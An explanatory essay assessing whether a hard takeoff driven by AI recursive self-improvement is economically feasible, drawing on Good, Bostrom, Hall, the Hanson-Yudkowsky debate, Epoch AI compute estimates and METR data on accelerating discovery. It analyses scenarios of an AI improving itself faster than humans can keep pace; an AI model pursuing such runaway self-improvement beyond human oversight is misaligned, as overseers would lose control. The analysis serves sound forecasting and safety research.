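# Is a hard takeoff economically feasible? Research feedback loops and the output of a single AI

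## What a hard takeoff is and what would have to drive it

A hard takeoff is a rise in artificial intelligence from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability within days to months, too fast for the rest of the world to keep pace. The idea goes back to the 1960s. Its usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly treated hard takeoff as a question about intelligence, but it is also a question about economics, because research is a kind of production that takes labour, equipment and time. Its feasibility depends on how much new knowledge those inputs yield and how the yield changes as a field matures.

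### Measuring the speed of a takeoff

The most common scale for takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, a fast takeoff on this scale lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A hard takeoff covers Bostrom's fast case and the quick end of his moderate case.

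There is less agreement on how much smarter the machine has to become. The philosopher David Thorstad found in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that most advocates have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. A thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would take almost 350 years at 2 percent annual growth, twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years, and six months if it doubled every eighteen days. Most advocates therefore picture hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's version, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18, so most of the gain comes in the final month.

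Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3 percent growth a year, roughly the recent pace, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore still be far outside modern experience, and much quicker than Bostrom's slow case.

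AI Impacts looked for historical cases in which output doubled more than four times as fast as it ever had before, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. A period between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, probably qualifies too, though records from then are sparse. No later period, including the Industrial Revolution, qualifies.

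However, output can be a misleading measure of what AI can do. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. If the AI part starts small, even smooth progress barely affects total output until late. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows at 3 percent. Total output then grows by about 4 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third and more than 400 percent in the fourth. This economy fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even though its AI sector grew at a constant rate.

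Capability can also run ahead of output, because firms take time to adopt what is available. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which concerns how quickly AI improves, from an impact takeoff, which concerns how quickly AI changes some part of the world. In a longer report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured a capabilities takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson also pointed out that this could take less than a year without any sudden jump, if AI improved fast enough. A hard takeoff concerns capabilities, and output matters to it mainly because income pays for the chips and research that could keep it going.

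### Three claims under one name

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for at least three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that AI helps with AI research, which is plainly true in late 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November, describes AI agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments and humans directing them.

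Full automation is a stronger claim, and the AI Security Institute reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for it. According to the institute, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research as automatable once AI can by itself make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Laboratories might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption.

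Another claim is that progress feeds on itself. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in which progress keeps getting faster even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. A hard takeoff requires only that growth be fast enough, for long enough, to reach far superhuman ability. An acceleration that stopped after two doublings would be remarkable but would fall well short of that.

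None of these claims implies the next. Almost any technology helps make its successor, as computers help engineers design new computers, so assistance alone proves very little. A fully automated laboratory could slow down year after year if each discovery were harder than the last. Progress could also accelerate before automation was complete if AI's contribution grew quickly enough.

Published examples of conflating them are easy to find. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as "autonomous runaway AI research acceleration" and places the world in its early-to-middle stages, based on a measured speed-up at the AI company Anthropic. That measurement is good evidence that AI helps with research, but it does not establish that the process is autonomous or that it will run away. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026),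 a report on an expert workshop, notes that some observers similarly take AI's growing role in the research pipeline as evidence that full automation is coming. It may be coming, but AI's growing role would look much the same if the last few tasks proved hard to automate.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

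The last step needs a premise about the returns to research. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that the successor manages a 5 percent improvement, the next one 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. An explosion requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly and that the time and expense of each round not grow too much. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that Good's conclusion can fail if ideas become harder to find or if some other input limits the feedback loop.

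Good's definition also compares the machine with one person at a time, but large teams design modern AI, using published work from around the world and chips from a long supply chain. A machine somewhat better than the best individual engineer would at first be one more excellent engineer in a very large enterprise. It might matter far more if it were cheap to copy or very fast, but that depends on costs and quantities that Good's argument leaves out.

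### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom gave the argument a form that makes the missing premise easier to see:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A system that works on itself contributes more optimization power as it gets smarter. Bostrom expected this feedback to take hold at "crossover", the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

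Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked through what the equation implies. Write I for intelligence and let effort be αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution and β is the contribution of outsiders such as a human team. With constant difficulty k,

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty also rises in a straight line with intelligence, effort and difficulty grow together, their ratio settles towards a constant, and intelligence ends up growing by the same amount each year. The feedback is still there, but it no longer produces an explosion.

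The table shows how much depends on this one assumption. In each row, the system starts at intelligence 1, gets no outside help, puts in effort equal to its intelligence, and initially gains intelligence at a rate of 1 unit per year.

| How difficulty changes as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 12 months | 999 years |
| Rises with the square root | 10 months | 61 years |
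| Stays constant | 8 months | 6.9 years |
| Falls in proportion | 6 months | just under 1 year |

The first doubling takes between six months and a year in every row, so fast early growth is weak evidence about which row is right. The thousandfold rise takes from a year to a millennium. If difficulty falls, going from ten times the starting level to a thousand times takes about 36 days, which is a hard takeoff by any definition. Constant difficulty could also produce one, but only if the starting pace were about fourteen times faster than assumed here.

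Bostrom thought that the difficulty of improving AI might well fall once it reached human level. One missing insight might unlock a system that was otherwise ready, a machine that could read might quickly absorb the whole internet, and a project could buy more hardware. Readers have questioned each of these possibilities. One reply in the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, is that developers would already have used easily obtained text and cheap hardware on the way to human-level AI, and that both are one-off gains anyway. The guide's reconstruction of the argument also includes the assumption that difficulty will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, which is a lot to assume over such a long stretch.

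Benthall argued that improvement gets harder because a system finds the easy improvements first, and self-modification cannot take it past the limits of its hardware and data. These limits are real, but they may not be close. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so software still had a good deal of room to improve in 2019. This does not show whether AI could have found those improvements without growing supplies of people and computing power.

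### The economist's tools

Bostrom's "difficulty" combines several things that economists measure separately. The most useful measure is *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. In an example from *Superintelligence 6*, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. Its own staff spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5 percent of their working time, searching the web, so the faster engine makes them about 0.05 percent more productive. The elasticity is therefore about 0.005, and the feedback loop is far too weak to notice.

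*Diminishing returns* set in when further effort yields less than earlier effort did. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. Anglers catch the slow, trusting fish near the surface first, and later catches take hours or days. Drug research has followed this pattern. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Returns can also diminish when more people work at the same time, as when twice as many anglers fish from the same bank in an afternoon and catch less than twice as many fish. A laboratory that runs a million copies of an AI model at once could face both kinds of diminishing returns.

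Inputs are *complements* if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and *substitutes* if one can replace the other. In a bakery whose only oven is always full, a second baker adds little bread, because bakers and ovens are complements. Gas and electricity are substitutes, because either can heat the oven. Complements create bottlenecks. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can become faster without limit and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Linch, who thinks the acceleration is already under way, accepts this, and observes that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. Much of the disagreement over hard takeoff is about whether computing power for experiments is a bottleneck of this kind, or whether cleverer researchers can do without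 more of it.

A *stock* is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the water in a bathtub, and a *flow* is what adds to it over time, such as the water from the tap. In AI research, the most important stock is algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power is needed to reach a given level of capability. The flow is new improvements to it. A tap that delivers 10 litres a minute adds 10 percent in the first minute to a bath holding 100 litres, but only 1 percent once the bath holds 1,000 litres. For the stock to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, the flow has to grow as fast as the stock. For that rate to rise, the flow has to grow faster than the stock.

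This is why a report that AI has doubled researchers' output is not enough to tell us whether a hard takeoff is feasible. Doubling the flow once makes progress faster from then on, but a hard takeoff requires the larger stock to keep increasing the flow by enough to outpace the growing difficulty.

Whether that can happen depends on how much a single AI adds to the research of a world that already has millions of researchers, and on whether the feedback loop it joins is strong enough to keep accelerating. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length about the first question. The two questions could have different answers. One human-level system might add almost nothing, even if millions of copies would drive a powerful loop. Or a brilliant machine might speed up research a lot at first, but the loop could then weaken.

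## What one more researcher-equivalent adds to world science

A *researcher-equivalent* is the amount of AI work that adds as much to research as one full-time human researcher. The first human-level AI might supply only one, in a world that already employs about 12 million researchers. In the late 2000s, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall used this comparison to argue against a hard takeoff. His argument works well for a single machine of ordinary human ability, but much less well for an AI that a company can copy thousands of times.

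### Hall's argument

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether any machine could keep improving itself without limit. No known brain does, and the learning programs of the time all eventually stopped improving. One scientist can get stuck with the wrong assumptions, but Hall thought the scientific community could keep improving because its members hold many different assumptions, some of which will turn out to be right. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs, each at the level of a research scientist, and that a takeoff would therefore be slower than people feared.

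Hall developed the economic side of the argument in "Engineering Utopia", a 2008 conference paper, and restated it a year later in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. He criticized "seed AI" scenarios, in which a program rewrites itself so quickly that a superintelligence appears overnight. He called many of them circular because they "seem to assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point". A program as good as a human programmer should improve its own code about as fast as a human programmer would. To become superintelligent overnight, it would already have to be far better than people at programming, which is what the scenario is meant to explain.

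Hall estimated that 1 percent of Americans were scientists or engineers and that 1 percent of those, or 30,000 people, worked in fields related to cognitive science. He assumed that together they improved AI at the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Dividing that pace by 30,000 gives each person a contribution of 0.002 percent a year. A human-level AI that worked on itself full-time would improve at the same rate, so it would take about 35,000 years to double its ability.

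The same AI would do far better working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware every year, because it would get the full benefit of Moore's law, which is the work of whole industries. An AI that was good at designing chips should likewise sell chip designs and buy its software. Becoming more capable would not change this, because the market also improves. An AI that got better at making chips would still have to compete with Intel, which would be improving too. Hall found that his conclusion would hold even if his estimates were far off. If 300 people could do the work of his 30,000, an AI that devoted all its time to improving itself would still improve by only 0.2 percent a year. Hanson's UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools, raises a similar problem for firms.

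AI companies do trade much as Hall expected. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. But Hall assumed that an AI would put about 10 percent of its resources into improving itself, whereas OpenAI put about half of its computing power into research and training in 2025. His argument also assumes that an AI can buy what it needs. Anyone with the money can rent chips, but the best methods for training AI may not be for sale, because a developer that finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

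Some of Hall's supporting evidence is also out of date. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He also reasoned that if programming came easily to AI, programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive. This was reasonable in 2009, but AI agents now write code and run experiments. This weakens the charge of circularity, because an AI could be much better than its designers at some parts of AI research before it matched them at the rest.

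### One researcher among twelve million

Current data support Hall's basic comparison. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million people in 2023. With a world population of about 8.1 billion, that makes about 12 million researchers. Their number has been growing by 4.4 percent a year, so the world gains about 530,000 researchers annually, or about one a minute. A single human-level AI would therefore add about as much as the world normally gains in a minute.

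*Despite the Odds, Global R&D Spending Grew Again in 2024* (Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues, 2025), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates that the world spent $2.78 trillion on research and development in 2023, in 2015 prices adjusted for differences in the cost of living between countries. That is about $230,000 per researcher, including equipment and support staff. The total was about 2 percent of world output, which was therefore about $140 trillion in the same units.

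Research is worth more to society than it costs, because other people can use the ideas. A generous ceiling on its value comes from giving research the credit for all economic growth. At 3 percent growth, each year of research would then raise output by 3 percent permanently. If future income loses 5 percent of its value for each year of waiting, the return on a dollar of research is

(growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ research share of output = (0.03 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.02 = $30

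One more average researcher would create benefits worth about $7 million for each year of work. That is an excellent return on $230,000, but it is only 0.000005 percent of a year's world output. The true figure is probably lower, because growth also comes from a larger workforce, more machinery and better education.

One extra person makes more difference in a smaller field. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put the total staff of the leading AI laboratories at about 10,000 in October 2025, including people who do no research. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours also thought there were probably fewer than 10,000 researchers at the frontier (*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*). One more person would be 0.01 percent of a group of 10,000, which is 1,200 times the same person's share of world research. If progress rises in proportion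 to the number of researchers, a year's work by one more person would add 2.6 seconds' worth of progress to world science and 53 minutes' worth to frontier AI research.

Both figures should be lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If 1 percent more researchers produce only 0.5 percent more results (an elasticity of 0.5), the gains fall to 1.3 seconds and 26 minutes. The elasticity of 0.5 is only an illustration, but one extra researcher has a tiny effect at any plausible value.

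The choice between 12 million and 10,000 researchers matters a great deal once there are many copies of an AI. An AI that needed better chips, materials and power stations to improve would have to speed up a large part of world research. An AI that could improve through better software alone would mostly add to the work of a few thousand people. Those people also draw on published research from outside their companies, so 10,000 somewhat understates the size of the effort the AI would join.

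### How many copies one developer could run

In 2007 Hall thought that one human-level AI would need one of the ten or so most powerful supercomputers in the world, so it made sense to think about a single machine. His Foresight Institute essay also considered copies, in what he called a "fanciful example". In it, the 30,000 researchers create an AI that can do their jobs, resign in favour of 30,000 copies of it and spend their salaries on renting computers for the copies. Hardware and software both improve at the pace of Moore's law, and after a decade the copies do the work of about 5 billion people.

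Hall considered this an upper bound. The research workforce grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, so it takes almost six years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for a hard takeoff. But he held the hardware budget fixed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, not counting software improvements.

Epoch AI has also estimated how many workers a developer's hardware could replace, on tasks that AI can already do. The calculation uses tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. From OpenAI's hardware and its message traffic, Epoch AI estimated that the company's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. It then converted these into human work in two ways:

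- People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI could run about 80 million workers.
- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. On this basis the same output equals 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

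Combining the two gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The count already accounts for AI working through the night, because it compares 24 hours of computing with an eight-hour human day.

The estimate of 7 million assumed that OpenAI ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100 equivalents in total. If half of them ran models, the same method gives 13 million workers, slightly more than all the researchers in the world. Casey Milkweed estimated in *Compute as People* that an hour of expert work takes about half an hour on an H100, again only for tasks that models can already do. At that rate, the same half would give about 5 million workers.

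The table shows what different numbers of copies would add. It uses Epoch AI's central estimate, which works out at about 15 workers per H100 equivalent, and the illustrative elasticity of 0.5. It also assumes that the AI can do all of a researcher's job and that nothing else holds research back.

| Researcher-equivalents added | H100 equivalents needed | World research output | Frontier AI research output |
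|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 | +0.000004% | +0.005% |
| 100 | 7 | +0.0004% | +0.5% |
| 10,000 | 690 | +0.04% | +41% |
| 1.2 million | 82,000 | +5% | 11 times as high |
| 12 million | 820,000 | +41% | 35 times as high |

If an addition is more than marginal once it raises output by 10 percent, it would take about 2,100 copies, running on roughly 140 chips, to reach that threshold in frontier AI research. Reaching it in world research would take about 2.5 million copies and a tenth of OpenAI's hardware. One developer could therefore substantially affect its own field long before it made much difference to science as a whole.

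The estimate of workers per chip could be far too high. Models often give better answers when allowed more computing power, so the first AI able to replace a top researcher may need much more of it than GPT-5 does. Even if it needed a thousand times as much for each hour of work, OpenAI could still run about 13,000 copies on half its hardware, more than the entire staff of the leading laboratories. Hall's description of a lone worker would fit only if each copy took up a large part of a developer's hardware.

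A better objection to the table is that copies of one model may duplicate each other's work far more than people do. Hall wanted a community of AIs because its members would make different mistakes, but a million copies with the same training may well share blind spots. If the elasticity were 0.2 instead of 0.5, 12 million copies would raise frontier research output about fourfold, not 35-fold. Developers could vary the copies' training and instructions, but nobody knows how close this would bring them to the variety of a human research community.

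The copies would also need computing power that the laboratory could have used for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if experiments are the bottleneck and an AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the laboratory should run no copies at all. On this view, the value of AI researchers depends much more on how good they are than on how many there are.

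### Faster minds and better minds

Yudkowsky also thought that counting workers missed the point, although he drew the opposite conclusion about takeoff. Hanson had studied an economy of "ems", software copies of human brains, in which the main change was that firms could make workers as easily as they made computers. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), replied that this left out almost everything interesting. Given a fixed amount of computing power, a developer could use it to run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds. He ranked the returns as follows:

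quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Yudkowsky argued that faster thinking can achieve things that more thinkers cannot, because many tasks have to happen in order. A hundred people working for one year cannot usually do what ten people do in ten years. Several slow processors working in parallel cannot always imitate a fast one, although a fast one can imitate them. He made a similar argument about the quality of thinking. Human brains are about four times larger than chimpanzee brains, but he attributed most of the difference in ability to better mental algorithms. No number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output, so it would be useless to measure a human as some number of chimpanzees.

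Speed is the easier of the two to quantify. Hall calculated in 2007 that ten years of hardware progress would make a human-level AI a thousand times faster at the same cost. It could then read a book in a second and produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed. In hours of thought this equals 50 million people, and if Yudkowsky is right it would be worth more. But a week-long training run still takes a week, however quickly the AI thinks. An AI running at 50 times human speed could do about a year's thinking while it waited for the result. That would help it choose the next experiment well, but it would still have to run the experiment.

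The evidence on quality is weaker. Yudkowsky said he did not have enough data for numerical predictions, and he described part of his comparison as "considerable handwaving". Hanson replied that leaving these factors out of a model did not mean he thought they were negligible. The chimpanzee example shows that numbers cannot always make up for ability. However, it compares two species separated by millions of years of evolution, so it provides little evidence about the value of an AI slightly better than the best human researcher, which is the case that matters most at the start of a takeoff.

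Hall also took quality seriously, and suggested that the ability to improve without limit might begin just above the level of the average person. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might then only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might take off exponentially. He and Yudkowsky still disagree about the starting point. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI makes major gains by doing better computer science than its inventors, using computers it already has or can quickly rent. Hall would say that this assumes the superhuman ability that needs explaining. Yudkowsky could answer that AI projects will keep improving until one reaches that level, with or without an explosion. That answer removes the circularity but leaves open how large the gains would be after that.

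### What AI has measurably added by late 2026

If AI already supplies the equivalent of many researchers, some fields should be making discoveries faster. Publication counts are a poor test of this. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which scientists who used AI produced about 30 percent more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who did not. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers on the preprint server arXiv did not seem to contain more results, as measured by figures, tables and formal statements such as theorems. The number of papers grew fastest in AI itself, and Brand suggested that language models' biggest effect on open academic science so far might be more research about language models.

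METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to count discoveries directly in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). It collected long-running public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not they were credited to AI.

Discoveries of software security flaws rose sharply in 2026. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. Microsoft's count was about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, although only about 1 percent of its entries mentioned AI. Many of the new discoveries were minor. Of the 15 flaws in the data-transfer program cURL that showed some sign of AI involvement, 12 were of low severity. The number of flaws attackers are known to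 have exploited grew much more slowly than the number discovered. Searching for flaws suits large numbers of AI workers, because many copies can search different pieces of code at once and a working attack proves that a flaw is real.

METR found a likely but less certain acceleration in mathematics. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv roughly doubled between January and July 2026, but this may reflect easier paper-writing more than faster discovery. Progress on lists of open problems is a better measure, though the sample is small. AI helped solve three problems from the established lists that METR followed. Two of them were from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems, which had previously been solved at a rate of just under two a year.

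The third problem was the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale chose in 1998 as challenges for the next century. It proposes that any function built from polynomials that passes a certain test must have an inverse of the same kind. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

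Another case is Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture from 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Generations of mathematicians had not settled it, and in April 2026 Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, listed it among the ten most important. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Results like these can't be measured in average researchers, because nobody knows how many more it would have taken to find them, or whether any number would have been enough.

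METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area that matters most for a hard takeoff. It followed seven measures, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware and the speed of software for solving optimisation problems. AI had contributed to progress on two of them. In a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, a system from Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, which was not an unusually large improvement for the contest. In the contest to train a small language model quickly, the five improvements credited to AI made up a fairly small share of total progress.

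METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle". In January 2026 another group of researchers had reported new records on all five optimisation problems they attempted, using a simple model and very little computing power. One possible explanation is money, since companies have paid for enormous numbers of AI searches for security flaws. Another is that AI may be less effective, compared with people, at finding better algorithms. AI companies may also be keeping such discoveries secret, in which case public records would not show the acceleration that matters most. If money is the main reason, algorithms could speed up soon after developers decide to spend more on them. If finding better algorithms is harder for AI, the table above greatly overstates what millions of today's AI workers could add to frontier research.

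## The self-improving loops the economy already has

People were using tools to make better tools long before AI. Machine tools cut the parts for more accurate machine tools. Programmers use old compilers, which translate human-readable code into processor instructions, to build new ones. Companies put their profits into better equipment and methods, which raise later profits. None of these loops has produced anything like a hard takeoff. Sceptics expect AI to follow the same pattern, while proponents reply that AI would improve the researcher, a part of the loop that has hardly changed in thousands of years.

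Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and their book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI becoming vastly more capable than anything else within weeks or hours.

Two of Yudkowsky's examples show why it is hard to predict growth from the presence of feedback alone. An optimizing compiler rewrites programs so that they run faster. If it processes its own code, it might become 50 percent faster, but it is no better at optimizing than before, so a second pass gains nothing. By contrast, if an investor with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent interest reinvests four-fifths of the interest, the investment grows by 4 percent a year and doubles about every 18 years, for as long as the bonds keep paying. But the interest rate stays at 5 percent however rich the investor becomes, and runaway growth would require the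 rate to rise with the size of the investment.

### How computers help to design computers

The loop that comes up most often in this debate is chip design. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers decide what a new chip should do and describe its circuits in code.
2. Software on existing computers turns the description into a layout of billions of components and tests whether it will work.
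3. Other engineers develop a manufacturing process for smaller components, and a factory makes the chips.
4. Computer makers put the chips into faster machines, which engineers use to design the next generation.

The loop needs computers, because nobody could lay out billions of components by hand, but an indispensable input can still have a low elasticity. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, with no other knowledge from that time. He guessed that chips would then double in power every 17 months instead of every 18, and invited anyone at Intel to correct him. Ten years of progress at the usual pace makes computers about a hundred times faster, so his guess implies an elasticity of about 0.012. At that elasticity, doubling the speed of the engineers' computers would speed up progress by less than 1 percent.

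Such a loop can grow steadily. Suppose each generation of chips takes 18 months, with 15 spent on human and factory work and 3 on computing. The next chip has twice as many components, so laying it out and testing it takes twice as much computing. The computers are now twice as fast, so the computing still takes 3 months and the generation still takes 18. The table compares this case with one in which the amount of computing stays the same, and one in which people and factories also speed up as much as the chips do.

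| | Computing work doubles each generation | Computing work stays the same | People and factories speed up too |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second doubling | 18 months | 16.5 months | 9 months |
| Third doubling | 18 months | 15.8 months | 4.5 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 15 years | 13 years | 3 years |

Growth runs away only if every step of the loop speeds up. Otherwise, the 15 months of human and factory work set a minimum for each round, even if the computing takes no time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows more generally that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the "generation time", the time each round takes, rapidly approaches zero. The generation time in chip manufacturing never came close to doing so.

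Real chips also became harder to improve, and the industry kept up the pace by employing far more researchers. Yudkowsky suggested that Intel may have spent only as much as it needed to achieve the improvement its market wanted. If so, the steadiness of Moore's law came largely from customers' money and additional engineers, both from outside the design loop, and we can't infer from it what the loop would have done without them.

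### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate with UberTool, an imaginary company that improves its own tools. He said one kind of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second, and a chain of these links can form a circle. When the circle is short and the links are strong, the tools may improve one another very quickly for a while. Hanson called these episodes storms. They usually end soon, and he thought no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

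UberTool plans to start a storm of its own. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why a small team of self-improving AIs should be more plausible.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better tools. His team worked on this for years, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up, though it had seemed well placed to pull away from the world if a head start in self-improving tools could let a small group do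 so. Hanson doubted that the project would have survived even if the team could have seen modern software. Good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have outgrown the world but gave different reasons. Word processing makes typing and editing easier, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the share of the work his tools could help with tenfold, an expected gain of 20 percent would really be 2 percent. The team also depended on other people's chips, software and electricity. If it created only 1 percent of the progress it used, making its own work 50 percent more productive would speed up its overall progress by 0.5 percent. Together, these two effects would reduce the expected 20 percent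 gain to 0.02 percent.

One underfunded team is a limited test, and Engelbart himself did not think that anyone had really tried his programme. When asked in 2010 how many of his ideas had been implemented, he half-jokingly answered "3.6%", according to Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*. The ideas that did succeed, such as the mouse and hypertext, are better evidence for Hanson because they spread around the world and almost all the benefit went to people outside the team. Yudkowsky described this as a "broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth.

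### Companies as self-improving minds

The novelist Ramez Naam applied the same reasoning to companies in 2014. He argued that Intel was already a superhuman intelligence that worked on improving itself. It used the brainpower of tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors. The result was Moore's law, which was impressive but gradual. Naam also thought that a mind twice as intelligent would probably be more than twice as hard to create.

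A reader of *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), a blog post that endorsed Naam's argument, objected that Intel's collective intelligence was growing exponentially as its chips and working methods improved. That may be true, but Naam was already describing steady exponential growth. A hard takeoff would need much faster growth, which Intel's self-improvement did not produce.

Another science fiction writer, William Hertling, in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014), agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff. He imagined an AI testing 1,000 possible improvements to itself, each needing 12 hours of training and checks. Run one at a time, the tests would take 1.4 years. Hertling assumed that the first AI would need 10,000 computers just to run, which would leave little room for testing ideas in parallel. That assumption looks too pessimistic now that developers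 have hundreds of thousands of chips. With enough computing power to run 100 tests at once, all 1,000 would take five days.

But Hertling also pointed out that an AI, unlike a company's staff, can be copied. He guessed that the world had at most a few thousand very strong human chess players, while millions of computers could run the best chess program. Intel had to recruit and train every new engineer, but an AI developer could copy its best AI researcher as often as its computing power allowed.

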